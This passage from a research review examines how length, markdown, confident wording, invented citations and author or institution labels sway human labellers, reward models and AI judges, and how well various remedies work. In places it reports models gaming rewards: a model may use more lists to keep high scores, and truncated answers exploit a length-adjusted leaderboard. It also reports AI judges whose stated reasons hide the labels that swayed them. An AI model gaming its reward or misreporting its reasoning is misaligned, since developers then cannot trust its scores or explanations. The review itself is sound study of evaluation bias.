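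The estimate of g can also be too low. If models write longer answers to questions that are hard for them, their longest answers may be their worst. This would lower the estimate, and style control would leave some of the advantage of length in the ranking.

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials on length and formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with results on outside benchmarks and found that the adjusted rankings did not measure capability any better than the raw ones. They therefore recommend publishing both rankings side by side, so that readers can at least see which models depend on style for their position.

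### Changing how people label

A more direct remedy would be to make labellers respond less to style, for example by having them score criteria such as accuracy and relevance separately. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that this is not enough. They showed workers some answers that a model had written to a different question. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions, neither of which depends on the question. A poor overall impression had affected the separate scores, even though the instructions asked workers to judge each criterion separately where possible.

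Wu and Aji more directly tested the effect of judging each aspect of an answer separately. This improved AI judges' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

Data labelled by AI also offer some evidence that scoring qualities separately may reduce the preference for longer answers. Zhang and colleagues compared two datasets judged by GPT-4. Winning answers were on average 36% longer than losing ones when GPT-4 gave an overall preference, and 13% longer when it scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately. But the datasets also contained different questions and answers, so separate scoring may not explain the whole difference.

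Scoring answers on separate criteria can even encourage long ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and longer answers satisfied more of these. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses rubrics to guard against bias in the labels, but tests them on flattery and gender discrimination, not length.

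Labellers could also look for errors before they give an overall score. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the overall scores of workers who did this correlated more strongly with the errors than the scores of workers who only judged quality. This may be partly because the first group was being consistent with its own error reports, which the second group had never seen. This procedure also would not help with errors that a confident tone had hidden.

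Three other obvious changes seem to have no direct published test:

- **Instructions to ignore length and formatting.** Hosking and colleagues gave all their error-checkers the same instructions, so their study cannot show whether different wording would have helped. Telling labellers how a confident tone might mislead them, as Russell and Tao did with typed essays, would be worth testing too.
- **Plain-text display.** The closest evidence comes from Scale AI, whose arena showed answers from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often with little formatting because the models did not supply it. They tended to rank lower, and adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from 9th place to 5th. An experiment could show the same two answers with formatting to half of the labellers and without it to the other half.
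- **Pairs of similar length.** *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) describes a study that matched human and AI articles for length, with averages of 351 and 334 words. But it had no unmatched group for comparison, so it does not show how much the matching changed people's preferences.

Removing formatting and matching lengths both have drawbacks. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, so removing it could make the label less accurate. And if developers train only on pairs of similar length, the reward model will learn little about when a longer answer is worth reading.

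### Changing how reward models learn

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change the training. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon, and had an AI model add that feature to the answer people had rejected. They then trained the reward model on these counterfactual pairs to prefer the answer people had chosen over the altered one.

After this training, reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases instead of 39.4%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The results varied by feature:

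| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

For lists, the training moved reward models further from human preferences, because the two had been about the same beforehand. The method always adds the feature to the losing answer, so it trains the reward model to penalize the feature rather than give it no weight. Developers could balance this by also adding the feature to some winning answers.

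The small gain for length is disappointing, since length has the most evidence of an effect in arenas. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured success by agreement with people, so if people overrate lists, a reward model that matches their judgments will overrate them too.

Zhang and colleagues compared two other methods. They deleted every pair in which an answer had bold type or a list, which removed 57% of the training data. Alternatively, they trained a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for format, and pushed the quality score to have no correlation with the amount of bold type or the number of list items. They then used only the quality score:

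| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers list | Accuracy on hard chat | Accuracy on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 89.7% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the preference for formatting, but deleting pairs made the reward model less accurate. The two-score method did not reduce accuracy on these tests, but Zhang and colleagues had removed test pairs where only one answer had the formatting. The tests are therefore less suited to detecting the method's main risk, which style control shares. If better answers really do use more lists, a quality score uncorrelated with lists must leave out some of that quality.

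Reducing one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this problem is general because reward models rely on several features that tend to occur together. If longer answers stop earning higher scores, a model trained on those scores may use more lists instead.

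Tests of a remedy therefore need to cover several features and check for overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test made of real Arena votes in which people chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test is only useful alongside one in which people chose the longer answer.

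## Length, formatting and labels in AI judging

Many developers now get preference labels from an AI judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Similar judges mark essays and review papers. In 2026 leading economics journals began using an AI tool to check papers before publication, as Popov reports in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026). One model may judge thousands of works, so its biases don't average out the way differences between human judges partly do.

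### What an AI judge sees

An AI judge needs only a prompt. Popov gave models a document and asked them to score the quality of its writing from 0 to 10, without explaining the score. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave models a question and two answers and asked for a verdict of A, B or tie, with reasons. AI reviewers typically get a whole paper, with criteria and rating scales like those of a conference.

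An AI judge usually receives a string of characters rather than a page. Bold type, for example, arrives as asterisks around a word, so a preference for bold must come from training, not from how the page looks. A judge that gets plain text can't respond to typesetting. People apparently do respond to it, since Popov cites a 2026 paper by James and Kjorstad in which research seemed better when formatted in LaTeX.

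Models can pick up human tastes by learning to predict text that people wrote, including reviews and criticism, and from the preference labels that developers usually train them on afterward. But a model can also have tastes that people don't share. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge favored AI-written stories far more than human judges did, although none of the judges knew who had written them.

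### Length and markdown

Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges on 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. Another 50 pairs each had a short answer and a version padded to about 2.8 times its length without new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

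| Judge | Bias toward markdown | Bias toward length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though the human sample is tiny. The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, so it may partly reflect the usefulness of headings and lists. The models also did not favor length regardless of content. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, Claude chose the complete answer every time and the other models did so at least 88% of the time.

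A harder test with newer models gave a more reassuring result. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) formatted wrong answers professionally and left the correct ones in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 97.6% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Google's Gemma 4 91.2%. The newer models may be less biased, but both results would also make sense if formatting mostly decides between answers of similar quality and seldom outweighs a mistake the judge can detect. Formatting would then matter most when developers compare two good models.

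### Invented citations and confident wording

Yin and colleagues found that invented citations misled the judges more than a confident tone did. When a wrong answer cited a nonexistent study and the correct answer cited nothing, Opus chose correctly 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 51.0%, which is close to chance. When the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one sounded hesitant, all three chose correctly at least 92% of the time.

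Both tests used questions from the same collection, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the difference. But the main results don't include the same answers without citations, so some of the mistakes might have happened anyway. A judge that cannot look up a cited source might also reasonably give it some weight, whereas a confident tone is no evidence.

Tone seems to matter more in peer review, where the judge has no correct answer to compare with the paper. In *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Six AI reviewers consistently scored the confident versions higher than the cautious ones. Scores differed much less between versions with features of native and non-native English, but the non-native versions contained no grammar errors,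 and the evidence of a penalty from human reviewers concerns such errors.

They interpret this as a reward for confident rhetoric, but it could equally be a penalty for hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges (words like "appears" or "may") per thousand words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the cautious versions had 13.6, so the cautious versions differed far more from the originals. That much hedging could also make a reader think the evidence is weaker.

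### Which rhetoric sways AI reviewers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, compared rewritten papers with the originals, which makes it possible to separate rewards from penalties. They had two AI models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions in opposite directions on six features, then collected scores from five AI reviewers. The average changes in the overall score were:

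| Feature | Rewritten in one direction | Rewritten in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | +0.29 (stresses favorable comparisons) | −0.30 (plays them down) |
| Novelty | +0.19 (assertive) | −0.35 (cautious) |
| Scope | +0.14 (broad) | −0.29 (narrow) |
| Contributions | +0.19 (signposted) | +0.05 (part of the narrative) |
| Technical language | +0.14 (formal) | +0.03 (plain) |
| Vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 (sophisticated) | +0.01 (simple) |

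Caution about novelty lowered scores more than assertiveness raised them, which fits the idea of a penalty for hedging. Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference, unlike in Armstrong's experiment with professors.

The features with the largest effects are also the closest to content. The rewriting models had to preserve the results, but they could reorganize tables and change how the paper interpreted its findings. An AI reviewer, like the economists who read edited papers, may have learned more about the research from a version that highlighted its best comparisons. In a less controlled experiment in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI rewriting raised the AI review scores of 60 papers by 0.45 points on average, but some of the added interpretations had no basis in the results.

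Li and colleagues also found that papers with low initial scores tended to score higher after rewriting and papers with high initial scores tended to score lower, which looks like regression to the mean.

### AI graders of essays

Style affects AI grades mainly when the work being graded is writing. In Jadhav's experiment, informal language lowered essay scores by up to 1.9 points out of 10. For answers in mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve combinations of model, subject and style produced a significant penalty.

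Length affects some AI graders less than it affects teachers. In one large set of essays, human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with length, according to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026). The AI grader relied less on length, although it marked more strictly overall. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) reports the reverse of the usual length bias in models small enough to run on a home computer.

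But the same paper found that a formula using only length matched human scores better than any of those small models did. A developer who chooses a grader by its agreement with teachers could therefore pick one that scores long essays higher, as teachers do, although some of that preference may be justified.

The evidence on writers' first languages is also only correlational. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined 12,100 essays from an English test. Within each proficiency band, the AI gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. The model may have responded to differences in phrasing that don't affect quality, but essays within a band can still differ in quality. A better test would be to rewrite the same essays with phrasing typical of different first languages and compare the scores.

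### Author labels in people and models

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave people and AI models the same test. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. In all, 556 people and 13 AI models chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. They saw no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's passage:

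| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The effect on the models persisted when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored," so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. People may have been swayed less because they can skim past a label, while a model processes every word of its prompt.

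The labels even affected a judgment with a right answer. One exercise banned the letter "e," and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose this version in 11 of 38 trials when it was labeled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31 under the correct one. But labels may not always sway models more than people. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source information biased people more than models when they judged logical fallacies.

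The models' explanations also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the text was labeled as his and criticized them as excessive when it was labeled as GPT-4's. A developer therefore can't rely on explanations to find the bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels naming an answer's date or source changed verdicts, but most judges almost never mentioned the labels.

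### File names and universities

Popov tested more recent models with only a file name as the label. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored four of Popov's own texts under names such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_ChatGPT." In a second study, the same models scored 90 AI-written texts, and all three gave files with an AI's name about 0.1 points less out of 10 than files with a person's name.

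The newer models aren't necessarily less biased, even though this effect looks much smaller than the one in the Queneau experiment. Haverals and Martin asked judges to choose between two passages, and a slight preference can decide many close choices, as it can when a taster must pick one of two wines.

The label's effect on single documents was also sometimes larger than the averages suggest. Labeling a file as Claude's rather than a rival's lowered Sonnet's score for a book excerpt by 0.56 points and raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75. Subtracting the average effect would leave most of the bias in Sonnet's scores for the AI-written texts, because only about 18% of the label-related variance in those scores came from effects that were the same for every text. For the other two models, the share was about 63%.

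An author's institution can have a larger effect. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that adding one sentence attributing a paper to a "world-leading lab" raised AI review scores by 0.25 points on average, while attributing it to a "lesser-known institution" lowered them by more than four times as much. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong affiliation bias.

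To blind an AI judge, a developer can easily delete the file name and the authors' names before sending the text, but the model may have seen the paper before. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, could name who wrote six out of ten recent papers because earlier versions or news coverage had been in its training data. It stopped recognizing the papers only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

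Blinding also has to apply to every paper. When Howell and colleagues added invented authors to the anonymous papers, the model recommended rejection less often, by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Optional anonymity is therefore as risky with AI judges as with human reviewers.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Developers can also correct for presentation after judging. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against those answers from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

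To remove this advantage, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = sigmoid(skill + g × tanh(d) + difficulty)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation, and g is the effect of length on the choice. The tanh function flattens out, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for a particular model. Dubois and colleagues then set d to zero and recalculated the win rate.

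Suppose a model's skill term is −0.4, g is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation shorter than the fixed ones. Leaving out difficulty, the total is −0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.76), or about −1.0, which gives a win rate of 27%. With d set to zero, the total is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%.

Changes of this size did occur on the real leaderboard:

| Model | Length relative to fixed answers | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate | Places gained |
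|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 21.4% | 32.7% | 10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.56 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model | 1.28 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |

After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate stayed between 41.9% and 51.6% whether it was asked for more or less detail. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07), which may mean that the AI judge had given more weight to length than Arena voters did. But those voters also like long answers, so agreement with them cannot show that the adjusted ranking is free of length bias.

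The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut each of GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless it was much better than the fixed answer and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of g reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

The models on that leaderboard are long out of date. Arena's style control has since extended the approach to formatting, and researchers have more recently tried to change how the judge compares the answers in the first place.

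### Warnings and second looks

One way to do this is to tell the judge about the bias. Yin and colleagues tried adding a warning to the prompt. They also tried a self-check, in which the judge examined its first verdict for a named bias and then decided again. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer, averaged across the three models:

| Feature of the wrong answer | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-check |
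|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Extra length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Confident tone | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

The warning worked best for citations but did not help with length or formatting. The self-check helped with all four. During the self-check, the judge often identified a cited source as fake but still described its verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

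Naming the bias seems to help. Opus's accuracy on the length test rose from 94.0% to 98.6% when it looked for length bias, but only to 94.8% when it looked for "any systematic bias." Yin and colleagues consider the general check nearly as effective, and it was on some tests, but not on this one. The length result is in line with Reber and Greifeneder's suggestion that people need to know how a feature could mislead them.

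These results may be too favorable, because the wrong answer always had the suspicious feature. A judge that always voted against the answer with citations would get a perfect score on that test. A fairer test would include correct answers with real citations, to check whether the warning makes the judge distrust those too.

Telling AI reviewers to be strict doesn't seem to be enough to keep rhetoric from swaying them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a stricter review prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

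### Swapping, rubrics and reasoning

Soumik compared other common remedies on two sets of real questions. On MT-Bench, success means agreeing with a human preference. LLMBar consists of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal. The ranges cover the five judges:

| Remedy | Change on MT-Bench (points) | Change on LLMBar (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging in both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differ | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
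| Scoring five criteria before the verdict | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0.0 to +13.0 |
| All three | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Swapping the order of the answers prevents one from winning just because it came first. It hurts performance on LLMBar because a tie is never the right verdict there. It hardly affected the preference for markdown.

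Reasoning step by step was the safest choice for accuracy. It also reduced the bias toward markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. But it raised GPT-4o's bias toward length from −0.04 to 0.26, which a developer who checked only formatting would miss.

Combining all three remedies gave Claude the largest gain in agreement with people, 11.5 points, but its bias toward markdown rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can therefore become more accurate overall without becoming less sensitive to presentation. Scoring by criteria carries a similar risk. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a structured prompt of this kind made judges more responsive to assertive wording, perhaps because a confident answer scores well on criteria such as authority.

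### Standardising answers and using several judges

Removing markdown from both answers would necessarily eliminate the preference for it. Soumik recommends this but did not test how it affects accuracy, which could suffer when a table or list makes an answer clearer.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested rewriting both answers in the same style as a remedy for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. Rewriting cut the measured bias from 18.7% to 7.2% in a small Llama model and from 8.4% to 5.9% in a small Qwen model. The shared styles were "attractive" and "humorous" rather than neutral. These figures do not show whether the judges became more accurate, and the rewriting model could also correct or introduce mistakes.

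A reference answer might help the judge notice errors in a polished response. Soumik tried this and also tried a panel of judges from different companies, but left both out of the main comparison. The single judges' biases suggest that averaging all five verdicts would leave a bias toward length of about 0.18, because two of the five leaned slightly toward shorter answers. The bias toward markdown would still be about 0.53, because all five shared it.

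### Thousands of matched pairs

AI judges are much cheaper to test than human panels. Popov collected 10,944 scores for about $36, or a third of a cent each. Every request starts a new conversation, so the same judge can score both versions of a text with no memory of the first, whereas James had to wait two months between rounds.

Collecting many scores on only a few texts can give false confidence. Popov's first study collected 152 scores from each model for every combination of text and file name. This measured the effects on its four texts very precisely but revealed little about other texts. Because the effects varied so much between documents, the second study's 90 texts, with only 12 scores per combination, were a better use of the money.

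The test also has to give the judge documents the same way it will receive them in practice. When the file name was part of the prompt, adding Claude's name raised Sonnet's average score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When Sonnet opened the document as an uploaded file, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. A journal that tests its AI reviewer with pasted text could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong for the PDFs that authors submit.
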